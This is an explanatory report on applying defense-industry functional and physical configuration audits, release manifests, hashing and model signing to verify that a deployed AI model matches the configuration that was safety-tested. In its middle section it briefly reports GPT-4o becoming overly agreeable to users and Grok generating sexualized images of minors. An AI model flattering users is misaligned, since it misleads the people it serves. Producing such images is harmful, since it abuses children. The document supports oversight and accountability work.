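# Functional and Physical Configuration Audits for AI Model Releases

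## Configuration audits and the problem of matching a tested model to a released one

A configuration audit is a formal check that a product matches the documents that describe it. Defense and aerospace programs run two before they accept a new system. The functional configuration audit compares the system's requirements with its test evidence, and the physical configuration audit compares the built item with its design documents. Both are part of configuration management, the engineering discipline of keeping a product and its records consistent as they change.

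Developers of AI models face a similar matching problem. Before a release, a developer typically tests the model for dangerous abilities and harmful behavior and publishes the results. Users then reach a model with the same name, often over the internet and on computers that the developer controls. Users cannot tell from the name alone whether they are reaching the same combination of software and settings that the developer tested. A different combination might be just as safe, or safer, but the published results are not evidence of that.

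### Five functions and an ignition switch

Configuration management has a standard text, EIA-649, which dates from 1998. The current edition, *EIA649C Configuration Management Standard* (2019), comes from the engineering standards body SAE and applies to any product, whether "a facility, software, an airplane or a machine screw". The standard, as quoted by the US highway agency FHWA, defines configuration management as a process for keeping a product's performance, functions and physical attributes consistent with its requirements, design and operational information throughout its life. The requirements, the documents and the actual product therefore all have to agree.

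The standard divides the work into five functions: planning, identification, change management, status accounting, and verification and audit. A faulty ignition switch shows what each function is for. In the early 2000s, General Motors fitted the Chevrolet Cobalt and other small cars with a switch that slipped too easily out of the "run" position, which stalled the engine and kept the airbags from inflating in a crash. MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) reports that GM admitted a toll of over 50 crashes and at least 13 deaths.

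Planning comes at the start of a project. In *Configuration Management Best Practices*, Duncan and Lager (2014) describe a plan in which the manager sets out who is responsible for what, which procedures apply, and which requirements suppliers must meet. (Lager was the principal author of the original EIA-649.) GM's switch shows why the supplier requirements matter. An outside company, Delphi, supplied it, and some of the facts that GM's investigators later needed were in Delphi's files.

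Identification means choosing what to control and naming it. A configuration item is a part, or group of parts, that a project identifies, changes and audits as one unit. The ignition switch could be an item by itself, or the whole steering column could be one. A finer division gives more control but creates more paperwork. Each item gets a unique identifier and a set of documents. Once the responsible people approve those documents, they form a baseline, an agreed description of the item's configuration at one moment. Engineers judge later changes against the baseline, and each approved change updates it. NASA's *Configuration Management*, a chapter of the agency's systems engineering handbook, lists four baselines for a product, from top-level performance requirements to an "as-deployed" baseline, which the agency sets when the design is ready for flight. NASA warns in its software guidance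 that if items and their documents are not properly identified, nobody can control changes, keep accurate records or carry out a meaningful audit.

Change management begins once the baseline exists. Someone proposes and justifies a change, others work out its effects on cost, safety and neighboring parts, and a board approves or rejects it. Engineers then make the approved change and verify it. At GM, one engineer did most of this alone. Valukas (2014), whom GM had hired to investigate, told the Senate in *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* that this engineer had approved an ignition switch that was far below GM's own specification. In 2006 the same engineer approved a revised switch that was harder to turn, but kept the old part number.

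The revised switch was an improvement, but much of the later trouble came from not giving it a new part number. Status accounting is meant to prevent such trouble by recording what each configuration is, which changes are approved, and where each version is in use. GM's slides, *2005-2007 Cobalt/Pursuit/G5 Front Airbag Non-Deployment* (2014), show investigators trying to rebuild that record years later. The new switch had a taller plunger and a spring with more coils, and it passed validation in April 2006. Because the part number stayed the same, nobody could tell when it had entered production. The investigators had 23 reports of airbags failing to inflate in cars from model years 2005 to 2007 and none that they attributed to the switch in cars from 2008 to 2010, yet their records listed the same switch for all of them. In May 2012 they measured how hard the key was to turn in cars at a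 salvage yard. Even that left doubt, because a garage might have replaced any of the switches.

A functional configuration audit checks whether test evidence shows that an item meets its stated requirements. The auditor goes through the requirements one by one and looks for the test, inspection or analysis that covers each. An audit of the GM ignition switch would have compared the specified turning force with the measured one. GM's chronology includes an October 2004 report that the key took little effort to turn and might turn during driving. Staff closed the report without action, under a code meaning "part met requirements".

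A physical configuration audit checks that the item as built or delivered matches its approved documentation, whatever its test results were. An expert working for a law firm that was suing GM finally exposed the 2006 change through a rough version of this check, comparing two switches from different model years and finding that they differed. GM's own records could hardly have revealed the difference, since they listed both switches as the same part. GM began the recall in February 2014, nearly eight years after the improved switch had passed validation. According to WardsAuto's *GM Pledges to Fix Safety ‘Failures,’ But Questions Remain*, the company then changed its rules so that one person could no longer order a part change without reporting it to superiors.

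Audits also continue after acceptance. Duncan and Lager say that operators must periodically compare a product in use with its current baseline and, above all, confirm that approved modifications were made.

### What there is to match in an AI model

The core of an AI model is its weights, the numbers that training produces. A snapshot is one saved version of those weights. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples, usually to change how the model behaves. It produces a new snapshot, even if the developer keeps the old name.

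A hosted model's configuration consists of its weights and its serving stack, which is everything between a user's request and the weights. The stack includes the inference software and hardware that run the model, any tools the model can use, and, in a commercial service, a system prompt, safety filters and routing software. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the developer places before the user's input. A safety filter is a separate program, often a smaller model, that screens requests or answers and blocks some of them. Routing software directs each request to a particular model.

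A safety evaluation tests what a model can or will do that might cause harm, for example by measuring how often it refuses requests for help with a weapon. Developers report the results in a system card, which is usually published with the release. The evaluation may cover the weights alone or the weights with some or all of the surrounding system. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), developers layer their safeguards across training, deployment and monitoring after release, so that one failure does less damage. This approach puts part of the model's safety outside the weights, so a weaker filter could make the service less safe even if the weights stayed identical.

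In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) sort the possible changes by where they occur. Model-layer changes alter the weights, through fine-tuning or quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision to save memory and computing. System-layer changes affect prompts, filters, routing, tools and the like. Surface-layer changes are differences between the ways of reaching a model, such as a chatbot and the programming interface (API) that other companies' software uses. They call a change at any layer a "silent update" if it materially affects what users see and the provider does not disclose it.

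Two people can check whether their copies of an ordinary file are identical by comparing hashes. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and in practice it changes if any bit of the file changes. Security researchers routinely rely on this. For example, a report on a router's firmware can include the hash of the version it covers, so any owner of that router can check whether the report applies to their copy.

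Whether the same method works for an AI model depends on how people get access to it. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can download a copy, which stays the same unless its holder changes it. With a hosted model, the user sends text to the developer's computers and gets text back, so the user has no file to hash.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, offers models both as downloadable weights and through an API. Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*, noted on 12 August that the weights of April's V4-Pro were available for download, while the new version was available "via API only". DeepSeek (2026) told API customers in its release notice that "Model names remain unchanged". Customers who kept calling the API by the same name therefore got a different model, while anyone who had saved the April weights still had the April model. In September DeepSeek retired another model, V4-Flash,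 and announced that requests under the old name would temporarily go to its successor, V4.1-Flash (DeepSeek, 2026). Customers could learn of both changes from the notices, but not from the model name in their own software.

Someone who downloads a model's weights and runs them at home has the exact file, but supplies the system prompt, the inference software and any filter. If the developer's tests included a filter, the home version differs from the tested one in a part that matters for safety, and comparing hashes of the weights will not reveal this difference.

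### From a delivered part to a hosted service

After a customer inspects, accepts and installs an aircraft part, the maker cannot swap it remotely for a different design. Someone has to go to the aircraft to change it, so a physical audit on the day of delivery remains good evidence for a long time.

A hosted model stays under the developer's control. The developer can change any part of it at any time, for all users or for some, while the interface stays the same. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, point out that the service also assembles its configuration anew at each request. Two people who use the same model name at the same moment may reach different configurations because they live in different countries or because one of them is in a trial group. On this view, the phrase "the deployed version" can be misleading, since an auditor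 may face several versions at once, each serving a different share of users.

Most of these changes are made for innocent reasons. Ristea and Mavroudis list maintenance, safety improvements, capacity management and staged rollouts, but their examples show that such changes can still cause confusion. In April 2025, users noticed that OpenAI's GPT-4o had become oddly agreeable. The company traced this to a training update that gave too much weight to users' short-term approval, and withdrew it within four days. The model's name did not change, so researchers who had evaluated it a few days earlier could not tell whether their findings still applied. At the end of that year, reports emerged that xAI's Grok could produce sexualized images of minors, and regulators in several jurisdictions intervened. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, it is still unclear which version produced the images and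 which one fixed the problem.

Frequent change alone is no reason to think that configuration audits fail for AI. Delivered products change too, and configuration management developed to deal with this. Navies, for example, keep ships for decades and replace their parts many times. In a guidebook, NASA asks for more rigorous configuration management in software than in hardware because software is so easy to change.

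The harder difference is that users of a hosted model cannot inspect it directly. The owner of a ship knows when it goes in for a refit and can send an inspector aboard. The expert in the GM case could obtain two switches and compare them, without GM's cooperation and against its interests. A user of a hosted model cannot access last month's configuration unless the developer has kept it running, and can examine this month's only through its answers. Abraham and Bucknall looked at nine developers that sell access to their own models, and found none that published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model on offer was the one described in the safety documents.

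A developer that serves a model from its own systems has one advantage over GM, which had sold hundreds of thousands of cars and had no list of which switch was in which car. The developer could, in principle, record which configuration answered each request and replace a faulty one everywhere within hours. Central control makes good status accounting easy, but it also makes unnoticed changes easy, so the result depends on what the developer chooses to do.

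EIA-649 also assumes an acquirer, who specifies the requirements or buys and uses the product. A defense ministry in that role has a contract and a right to inspect, which members of the public using a chatbot lack. The standard allows the acquirer to be a department within the company making the product. Without an outside body to fill the role, an AI developer is in roughly that position, since it writes the safety requirements, runs the tests, approves the changes and reports on all of it. This is a particular problem for the functional audit, which needs a requirement to check against. If a system card reports that a model refused 97% of harmful requests but no document states what rate the developer required, an auditor can confirm that the test took place and the figure is accurate, but cannot say whether the model passed.

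## How functional and physical audits work in defense programs

Defense buyers set the criteria for passing in the contract. For example, a government agency that orders a radar first approves a specification, and the contractor then builds and tests the radar. The agency and the contractor carry out the functional audit together, and the physical audit happens at the same time or later.

### From Air Force guide to industry standard

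The Electronic Systems Division, which bought electronic systems for the US Air Force, set out the basic procedure in its 1971 *Guide for Technical Reviews and Audits*. Both audits came near the end of a series of reviews that began with the requirements and then covered the design. In later decades the military put such rules into standards that contracts could make binding, notably MIL-STD-1521 for technical reviews and audits and MIL-STD-973 for configuration management.

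In 1994 the Department of Defense began to move away from this system. It would ask contractors how they intended to work and judge their answers against industry standards, instead of imposing its own management standards. In most cases it would also control only what a product had to do and leave the design details to the contractor. The department adopted EIA-649 and cancelled MIL-STD-973 in September 2000. Its handbook *Configuration Management Guidance* (2001), better known as MIL-HDBK-61A, gives guidance for the new arrangement. The handbook is not binding, and according to its foreword, contractors do not have to comply with it even if officials cite it as a requirement.

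EIA-649 was an awkward replacement for a military standard. The foreword to a later edition describes the text as "not written as a requirements document, per se", and defense contracts applied it inconsistently (Gurule and Christensen, 2015, *EIA-649-1 Configuration Management Requirements for Defense Contracts*). In 2010 the Air Force argued for reinstating several of the old standards, including MIL-STD-973. A working group concluded the next year that no existing standard met the Defense Department's needs.

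The department issued an interim military standard in 2013 while another group, chaired by Christensen, drafted a lasting one. That group worked through more than 3,750 comments from officials and industry. It produced EIA-649-1, which came out in November 2014 and turns the principles of EIA-649 into "shall" statements for defense contracts. The buyer uses an accompanying worksheet to choose the requirements a program needs, so two contracts that cite the standard may include different requirements.

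All of these documents have newer editions. EIA-649 is now in edition C, and the current defense version is SAE International's *EIA649_1A Configuration Management Requirements for Defense Contracts* (2020). MIL-HDBK-61B replaced 61A in April 2020. According to the Defense Standardization Program (2021), 61B is 60% smaller because most of the content is now in SAE's documents. The latest version of the Department of Defense's *Configuration Management Guidance* in ANSI's catalog is MIL-HDBK-61B(1).

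The 2001 handbook is therefore out of date as official guidance, but it is still a good place to learn how the audits work because it describes them in detail, down to the forms and signatures. It uses "deviation" for an approved departure from the baseline, while EIA-649 and the current defense forms use "variance".

### The functional audit

A functional audit cannot start without an approved specification. Defense specifications of this type list the requirements in section 3 and the ways of verifying them in section 4. About 60 days before the audit, the contractor draws up an agenda listing the items to be audited and the documents the team will need. The audit usually takes place at the contractor's plant. One person from each side chairs it, and the team splits into groups by expertise.

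The contractor also prepares a verification matrix, a table that links each requirement to its evidence. Suppose that an air force orders software to warn air traffic controllers when two aircraft are going to pass too close to each other. Part of the matrix for this invented program might look like this:

| Requirement | Method | Procedure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn at least 60 seconds before aircraft pass too close | Test, 500 simulated encounters | TP-12 | Shortest warning 64 seconds |
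| Track 400 aircraft at once | Test with 200 aircraft, then analysis | TP-15, AN-03 | Projected processor load 71% |
| Restart within 30 seconds of a power cut | Demonstration | TP-21 | Restarted in 18 seconds |

The second requirement relies partly on analysis because the contractor's simulator can produce only 200 aircraft. The Electronic Systems Division allowed analysis or simulation where tests could not completely verify a requirement, if the results were enough to show that the item would perform as specified. It also made contractors list any required functional tests that had not been recorded, so a gap in the matrix is a finding, as a bad result is.

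Auditors spend most of their time reading. They check that the test procedures match the specification, that the testers followed the approved version of those procedures, that the reports are accurate and complete, and that engineers have built in and verified every approved change. If the evidence seems insufficient, the team can recommend repeating a test or adding one. For software, the 1971 guide required the contractor to begin with a briefing on the test results, including any requirements the program had failed to meet and a proposed solution for each.

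The test results also have to come from the right unit. During development, the only available unit may be a prototype with some handmade parts. The Electronic Systems Division required the audited configuration to be "representative" of the one going into production. If the contractor had built no prototype or preproduction unit, the audit used the first production unit. The team also checked the contractor's list of drawings to make sure the drawings documented the tested unit. For software, the Department of Defense has auditors check that the test results and documents refer to the correct version.

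People can disagree about whether a prototype is "representative." A prototype radar with a different paint color clearly represents the production model, but one with a different power supply may not. The functional audit does not settle every such question, so the physical audit has to identify the remaining differences.

When auditors find a problem, they record the item, the requirement, the discrepancy and a recommended action on a form. The group's leader reviews the form, and an executive panel of senior people from both sides decides whether to put it to the contractor. The contractor typically has a few hours to reply. It can accept the problem and propose a remedy, supply information that resolves it, or dispute either the finding or its obligation under the contract. The panel then closes the item or assigns further work with a deadline, and both chairs sign the form.

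The Electronic Systems Division's sample paperwork for physical audits distinguishes a comment, which the contractor should look into but need not act on, from a discrepancy, which the contractor must correct before the item can pass. The distinction is just as useful in a functional audit. Without it, a team could miss a serious failure among dozens of remarks about wording.

The audit produces a set of certifications. Each begins with an assertion, for example that the reports completely document the verification and that the design meets its specification. The auditors then mark the evidence as acceptable or unacceptable, attach lists of the documents they reviewed and the discrepancies they found, and sign. A later reader can see which document revisions each signature covers.

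These records also have a legal use. If someone sues over a defective design, a US court may consider whether the government exercised its own judgment over that design. The handbook recommends audits and design reviews as a way to document that it did, so contractors have their own reason to want a thorough record.

### The physical audit

The physical audit begins with a particular unit, which the parties identify by serial number. The unit must be in its production configuration. The contractor supplies the detailed specification, the drawings, the minutes of the functional audit, and lists of missing parts and unfinished changes. The Department of Defense also expects auditors to have "unencumbered access" to the places where the contractor makes, assembles and tests the item. The audit therefore covers how the contractor builds the item as well as the unit itself.

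Auditors usually review a sample of the drawings. In an example from the Electronic Systems Division, a drawing shows four transistors of a certain type, and the auditors count the transistors of that type in the equipment. They also compare part numbers and serial numbers, and check that the unit includes all approved changes. A drawing that hasn't been updated with its changes is a warning sign, because anyone who uses it has to combine several documents correctly. The 2001 handbook allows at most five such changes per drawing.

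The factory builds the unit from written instructions, so an assembler may work from a process sheet and never see the engineer's drawing. Auditors check that the sheet cites the right revision of the drawing and calls for the same parts. They compare these papers with the engineering release records, which show what the designers approved, and with the quality control records, which show what inspectors accepted. They also look at parts on order. If the contractor bought spares early because they take a long time to make, the spares may fit a design that has since changed.

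In a physical audit of software, auditors compare the delivered files with the version description document, which lists what belongs to a release and takes the place of the drawings used for hardware. They also check that the manuals describe the same version. In 1971, auditors examined card decks and tapes, and compared detailed flow charts with the code.

By 2001 the Department of Defense was asking for a stronger check. The contractor had to show that compiling each software item from the source code in its library gave a result identical to the item up for delivery, using only tools that the government already owned or would receive. This rebuild can fail because the library holds the wrong source code, because someone altered the delivered file, or because the program depends on a tool that exists only on one engineer's computer. In the last case the delivered program might work well,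 but the government could not maintain it without that engineer.

Sometimes a unit doesn't match its approved documents and the customer wants it anyway. For example, a contractor waiting for a delayed part might offer ten radars with a substitute. A variance allows this for a stated number of units or a limited time, if the units are suitable for use. It leaves the approved documents unchanged, so the eleventh radar must have the original part. The variance request has to identify every affected unit by serial number or a similar identifier. Otherwise, a mechanic who opens one of the ten radars a few years later will find a part that is not in the drawings and have no way to trace it to the variance.

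The Department of Defense sorts these requests by seriousness. A critical request involves safety, and officials should approve it only in the most extenuating circumstances and with their commanding officer's consent. A major request affects matters such as performance, reliability or weight, and all other requests are minor. At the audit, the team checks that every departure it has found has an approved request. The form the government uses to accept delivery must refer to these approvals and list anything missing or unfinished.

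The physical audit also revisits whether the tested unit was representative. The 1971 guide required the minutes to record any difference between the configuration that passed its qualification tests and the one in the physical audit. Under the 2001 handbook, if the contractor has redesigned a part since the functional audit, the physical audit must verify that the new part also meets the performance specification. Without this check, a product could pass a functional audit in one form and a physical audit in another, and the test results would not apply to the product that the customer received.

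Finally, the auditors review the contractor's system for releasing drawings and controlling changes, because a weak system could let later units differ from the audited one without anyone noticing. If the audit succeeds, the approved documents become the product baseline, and later changes to the design need a formal proposal.

### Order, repetition and shortcuts

The functional audit normally comes before the physical audit or at the same time, since there is little point in finalizing the details of a design that does not work. AcqNotes, a reference site on defense purchasing, places the functional audit before low-rate initial production, the small run that precedes full manufacture. For hardware, the physical audit often waits until production has started, because development prototypes may not match what the factory will make. For software, the final tested program normally becomes the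 production version, so the Department of Defense allows both audits at once to save time and staff.

A large system may need to be audited in stages. Each partial functional audit covers one area of performance, and at a final meeting the team checks whether the contractor has dealt with all the problems from the earlier audits. Partial physical audits of hardware usually follow the assembly line, so that inspectors can see parts before other parts cover them. Some functional audits have to stay open for a long time because an item's performance can be verified only as part of the whole system. The team can then certify the rest and wait for the system tests.

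Each item needs only one full functional audit. The department stresses that a later design change does not require a complete retest. The change proposal specifies what engineers must verify, from a short comparison with the old design to a long series of tests. A physical audit may be worth repeating even if the design has stayed the same, for example when a factory restarts production after several years or a new contractor takes over a complicated product. In both cases, different people may be building from the same drawings, and they may read them differently.

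Audits are rarely useful early in a program, when the design is still likely to change. The government may leave some audits to the contractor. Since the reforms of the 1990s, it has often bought products by specifying what they must do, without taking control of the detailed design. In those cases, it normally runs the functional audit, and the contractor carries out the physical audit alone. The handbook still calls that internal audit essential, because the contractor needs a fixed starting point for controlling production.

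This division makes sense for a buyer who cares only about performance, but it means that nobody outside the company compares the product with its drawings. The handbook partly makes up for this by moving several checks from the physical audit to the functional one in such purchases, including those on the version description document, the software media and the delivery form. The government therefore still has some evidence about which software it is getting, even when it has no say in how the contractor wrote it.

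Contractors can reduce the work of both audits by checking the product throughout development and production and keeping records of those checks. When a change is made to a production line, for example, it is normally enough to confirm that the factory's instructions include it and to inspect the first units produced. The more the government trusts these checks, the less it has to examine later. Where appropriate, it may approve the contractor's process and skip the physical inspection.

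Skipping the inspection saves a lot of work on a product with thousands of parts, but it also removes a check on the process. A factory with excellent written procedures can still install the wrong part, and only someone who looks at the part will notice. Inspecting an occasional unit would keep some of that protection with modest effort.

### One program, two ways to fail

The invented warning software shows how the two audits can give different results. In March, version 3.2 passes its functional audit: its shortest warning is 64 seconds, and the requirement is at least 60. In April, controllers trying it out complain about false alarms. A programmer responds by reducing how far ahead the software looks, then copies the new file to the delivery disk and leaves the label at 3.2.

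In May the physical audit team compiles the approved source code from the library. The result does not match the file on the disk, so the software fails its physical audit. The March test report is still accurate, but it describes a different program from the one the customer is about to receive. The contractor could put the original file back, or it could propose the new setting as a formal change and test it, in which case it would discover that some warnings now come only 45 seconds ahead.

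Suppose instead that nobody changed the program after testing. The rebuilt file matches the disk, and the version description and manuals are correct, so the software passes its physical audit. But the shortest warning in the tests was 52 seconds, which is less than the contract requires, so the software fails its functional audit. The contractor could ask for a variance, but a late warning affects safety, so the request would be critical and the government should almost certainly refuse it. If the contractor repairs the program, the new version will need new test results and another comparison with its documents.

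### What a pass leaves open

Software could pass both audits and still be wrong for the job. Controllers might find in daily use that they need 90 seconds to redirect two aircraft rather than 60. The functional audit would not have caught this, because it compares the product with the specification, which required 60. In Department of Defense programs, if a product falls short of its specification, the contractor must correct it under the existing contract. If it meets the specification but not the users' needs, the government usually has to change the requirements or pay for a new design.

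Auditors only partly assess whether the testing was sufficient. They judge whether the tests cover the requirements, and one of the certifications states that the specification adequately defines the essential requirements and how to verify them. But a specification counts as adequate if the government could use it to buy more units of the same item. An auditor can confirm that the contractor ran all 500 simulated encounters and that each gave at least 60 seconds' warning. If all 500 involved aircraft in level flight, the software might still fail when an aircraft is climbing. An auditor following the specification would have no reason to object unless the specification mentioned climbing aircraft.

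The Electronic Systems Division limited what an audit established. When the government acknowledged that an audit had taken place, it did not approve everything in the minutes or release the contractor from meeting the contract. The sample certificate for a physical audit adds that a product baseline does not by itself mean the contractor has delivered a working system that meets the acceptance criteria. A signed certificate was evidence about a particular unit and set of documents, and the government kept its other tests.

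These documents offer less evidence of how well the audits work in practice. In an article about an award for the work, the Defense Standardization Program credits the department's consolidated set of configuration management standards with saving $4.5 million a year and improving quality by 10%. These are the program's own figures, and the savings come from changes such as maintaining fewer documents and retraining fewer staff, so they don't measure how many faults the audits catch.

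The 2001 handbook describes how records stop matching the equipment after delivery. Crews take parts from one vehicle to repair another, make changes without permission, or are too overworked to finish the paperwork. Sometimes the mismatch is so large that nobody can safely maintain or modify a unit until someone has worked out what it contains. The remedy is to inspect the unit against its approved documents, as in a physical audit, and then correct either the unit or the records.

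## Listing and hashing the parts of a model release

To compare an AI model with its documents, an auditor needs an equivalent of the version description document that defense programs use for software. A release manifest, which is a signed list of every item in a release with an identifier or hash for each, could serve as that equivalent. For a hosted model, the manifest has to cover much more than the weights.

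### What belongs on the list

For what Abraham and Bucknall call the model layer, the list needs the weights and their numerical precision. Quantization lowers that precision, usually by rounding 16-bit weights to 8 or 4 bits. Several hosting companies, for example, serve the published weights of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Together AI states that it serves them in a 4-bit format called MXFP4, but Groq and the other five hosts that Abraham and Bucknall examined did not disclose their precision. The cache, where the serving software keeps intermediate results about the conversation so far, also has a numerical precision.

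The system layer has the most items. One is the tokenizer, which cuts text into the numbered pieces, or tokens, that the model reads. A different tokenizer can turn the same request into a different input. The list should also include system prompts, safety filters and the score at which each filter blocks a request, the tools the model can use, and the routing rules. If the service uses retrieval, meaning it looks up documents and adds them to the user's request, both the document collection and the search software belong on the list. So does the inference budget, which limits how much computing the model may spend on an answer. The budget matters for safety because a model that fails a dangerous task in tests might succeed if the released version has more time to reason.

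Ristea and Mavroudis also count the serving code, the hardware and the inference parameters, such as the setting for how randomly the model picks its words. Hardware matters because different chips can round and add numbers slightly differently, which occasionally changes one word of an answer and then everything after it.

At the surface layer, the list must specify which ways of accessing the model it covers, because a chatbot may have a system prompt that the API lacks. Some services also switch models partway through a conversation, so a single chat can involve two configurations.

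### Which configuration a name refers to

People use a short name for all of this, and a safety claim about that name is useful only if they can tell which configuration the name refers to. Ristea and Mavroudis formalize the problem, starting with a set of identifiers and a set S of configurations. A resolution, r, takes an identifier i and returns the configuration it refers to, r(i), or ⊥ if it refers to nothing. In a registry of software packages, for example, a name and version number resolve to one published file. When the small package left-pad disappeared from the npm registry in 2016, its name resolved to nothing, and thousands of builds that depended on it broke.

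The result can also depend on who uses the identifier, when and where. A resolution is stable for an identifier over a context if every use of the identifier in that context leads to the same configuration. The context might be a period of time, a country, a group of users or a combination of these. Identifiers in Git, a system that programmers use to track versions of their code, vary in stability. A branch name such as "main" refers to the branch's newest version, so it may be stable for an afternoon but not for a year. A tag such as "release-2" should keep referring to the same version, but someone can move or delete it. A commit hash is computed from the content, so it cannot later refer to a different version.

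A safety claim is bound for use in a context if its identifier refers to the same actual configuration throughout that context, and unbound otherwise. Suppose an evaluator reports on 1 March that a hypothetical model, M, refuses 95 of 100 requests for help with a weapon. On 15 March the developer replaces the safety filter but keeps the name. The claim is bound for use from 1 to 14 March but unbound for March as a whole, even if the new filter is just as good, because the name M referred to two configurations that month.

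The identifier must also resolve to something. If the developer withdraws M in April, the name is stable throughout May because it leads to nothing every day, but nobody can get the configuration that the evaluator tested.

Ristea and Mavroudis therefore split a safety claim into two assertions. The first is that a tested configuration had some property, and the second is that people who use the identifier reach that configuration. More careful testing supports only the first. A developer needs better identifiers to support the second, and the obvious candidate is a hash.

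Replicate, a hosting company, already identifies each deployment by a hash of its content and keeps old versions available through its API. An evaluator can record the hash and call the same version months later. Abraham and Bucknall found nothing equivalent at the other six hosts or the nine developers in their sample. Customers still have to trust Replicate to run the version that the hash identifies, but its practice shows that fixed identifiers are workable in a commercial service.

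### From many files to one signed hash

The weights of a large model usually fill many files, so a developer needs a way to combine their hashes. Suppose that M's weights are in four files. A common type of hash, SHA-256, has 64 characters, but invented hashes of four characters are enough to show the steps:

1. A program reads each file from beginning to end and computes its hash. The results are 3fa1, 90c4, e27b and 5d08.
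2. The program joins the first two hashes into one string, 3fa190c4, and hashes that string to get b616. It does the same with the other two and gets 08ed.
3. It joins b616 and 08ed and hashes the result to get 7c1e, the root hash.

This structure is a hash tree. If someone changes a single bit in the third file, its hash changes, and so do 08ed and the root. The hash b616 stays the same, so anyone who compares the old and new trees can trace the difference to the third file without checking the hashes below b616. The tree also lets people check one file without having the others. To confirm that the third file belongs to the release, they need only that file, the hashes 5d08 and b616, and the root. For a release with 1,024 files, they would need ten hashes besides the root.

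*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry project Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends a flatter version. The developer hashes each file separately, lists the hashes in a standard order and format, and can then hash the list to get a single root. The order must be standard because the same entries in a different order would give a different root. Separate hashes save time because many processors can work at once and users can check only the files they need. For extremely large files, the developer can hash portions.

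Anyone can compute a hash, so the root alone does not show who published the list. The developer therefore signs the list with a private key, a number that only the developer holds. Other people use a matching public key to check that the signature came from that private key and that nobody has altered the list since. They then hash their own copies of the files and compare the results with the signed list, and the check fails if any file differs.

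The signature also needs a reliable date, because a developer could type any date into the list before signing it. The free signing service Sigstore records each signature in a public log that allows additions but no deletions, as Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) explains. The log entry gives outsiders evidence that the signature existed by a certain time. The model-signing software also accepts ordinary private keys, but a signature made that way has no independent date unless the signer obtains one separately.

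The date matters most if the developer signs before the safety tests, because the developer cannot later quietly substitute a different list. CoSAI advises signing as early as possible and again at publication, since an insider could alter the model between the end of training and release. If the two signed lists have the same root, the files did not change in between.

### Signing and ingredient lists in practice

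CoSAI recommends a common signing format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a single signature file that covers weights, configuration files, tokenizers and datasets. The signature stays separate from the model, so the developer does not have to repackage anything.

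NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalog this way since March 2025, according to CoSAI. IBM provides signatures for its Granite models but calls the feature experimental. OpenSSF has worked with Kaggle, Google's model-sharing site, on a prototype that signs models automatically when their authors upload them. These signatures are for files that people download, so users of a hosted model would need a further check on the server, such as hardware attestation.

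A signed list can also include claims about a model, such as its score on a test. The signature shows who made the claim and that nobody has changed it, but not that the claim is true. CoSAI says that signing does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness.

Bills of materials cover more of the system than model signatures usually do. A software bill of materials lists a program's components so that security staff can check whether they are running one with a known flaw. In May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published voluntary guidelines for an AI version with seven groups of entries. The entries include a hash of the model and the hashing method, the system's components and data flows, the infrastructure, and the author's signature.

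One useful entry records at what stage of the software's life the author made the list. A list made from source code before the build describes what the developers intended to ship, while a list made by analyzing the finished program describes what they built. An auditor doing a physical audit needs to know which kind of list they have.

The G7 list is less helpful on some items that matter for safety. It includes input and output filters only as examples of security controls, and has no separate entry for the system prompt, numerical precision or routing. A developer could list all of these under broader headings such as "system components", but could also omit them and still follow the guidelines. Under the guidelines, authors who lack access to the model file should also mark its hash as unknown, which a company that builds a product on someone else's hosted model would normally have to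 do.

### A manifest for model M

The release manifest below is for M, a model that a fictional developer offers through a chatbot and an API. "Hashed" means the item is a file that an auditor can check exactly. "Versioned" means the item has a label, and the auditor relies on whoever maintains the label to keep its meaning fixed. "Described" means the manifest can only include a written description of the item.

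| Item | Entry | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Four files, root hash 7c1e | Hashed |
| Tokenizer | One file, a94b | Hashed |
| Numerical precision | 8-bit weights made from 16-bit original d20f with converter 2.1; 16-bit cache | Described |
| System prompt | Template c3b2; today's date added at each request | Hashed |
| Safety filter | Filter model 19e6; blocks at scores above 0.8 | Hashed |
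| Retrieval | Copy of the help pages from 1 February, 66fa | Hashed |
| Calculator tool | Version 2.3 | Versioned |
| Web search tool | Live results from an outside company | Described |
| Routing | Rule set 14 | Versioned |
| Inference budget | At most 20,000 tokens of reasoning per answer | Described |
| Serving code | Software package e81d | Hashed |
| Hardware | Two approved types of chip | Described |
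| Surfaces | Chatbot and API; the API omits the system prompt | Described |

The developer could move some of these rows into a stronger category. For example, it could write the inference budget and the filter's blocking score into a settings file and hash that file, though an auditor would still have to confirm that the servers use those settings. Live web search is harder to record because the results change from minute to minute. The manifest can identify the search company and any blocked sites, but nobody can later reproduce exactly what the model read during a test.

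The developer can also publish an item's hash while keeping the item secret. For example, it can publish the root hash of M's weights, and an auditor with access to the weights can later check that they match. This works less well for a short system prompt, because an outsider could guess the wording and check whether its hash matches the published one. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random string to the prompt before hashing it and giving the string only to auditors.

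A hash also can't be used to recover a deleted file. If the developer deletes M's weights, 7c1e will still identify them, but nobody will be able to test them again.

### Matching files and matching behavior

A hash gives no information about how a model behaves, so a changed hash may or may not matter for safety.

Some harmless changes alter every file hash, such as converting weights from one file format to another without changing any of the numbers. One solution would be to hash the tensors, the blocks of numbers inside the files, in a standard form. The Sigstore documentation mentions tensors as a possible unit, but version 1.1.1 of the software supports only files and portions of files. Until it supports tensors, the developer has to keep a record of the conversion and show that the numbers stayed the same.

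Reducing the precision of a model's weights changes their values, so the result is a new artifact. CoSAI calls for a new signature whenever someone quantizes or fine-tunes a model. The signature matters because rounding can change how a model responds to harmful requests, and the direction is hard to predict.

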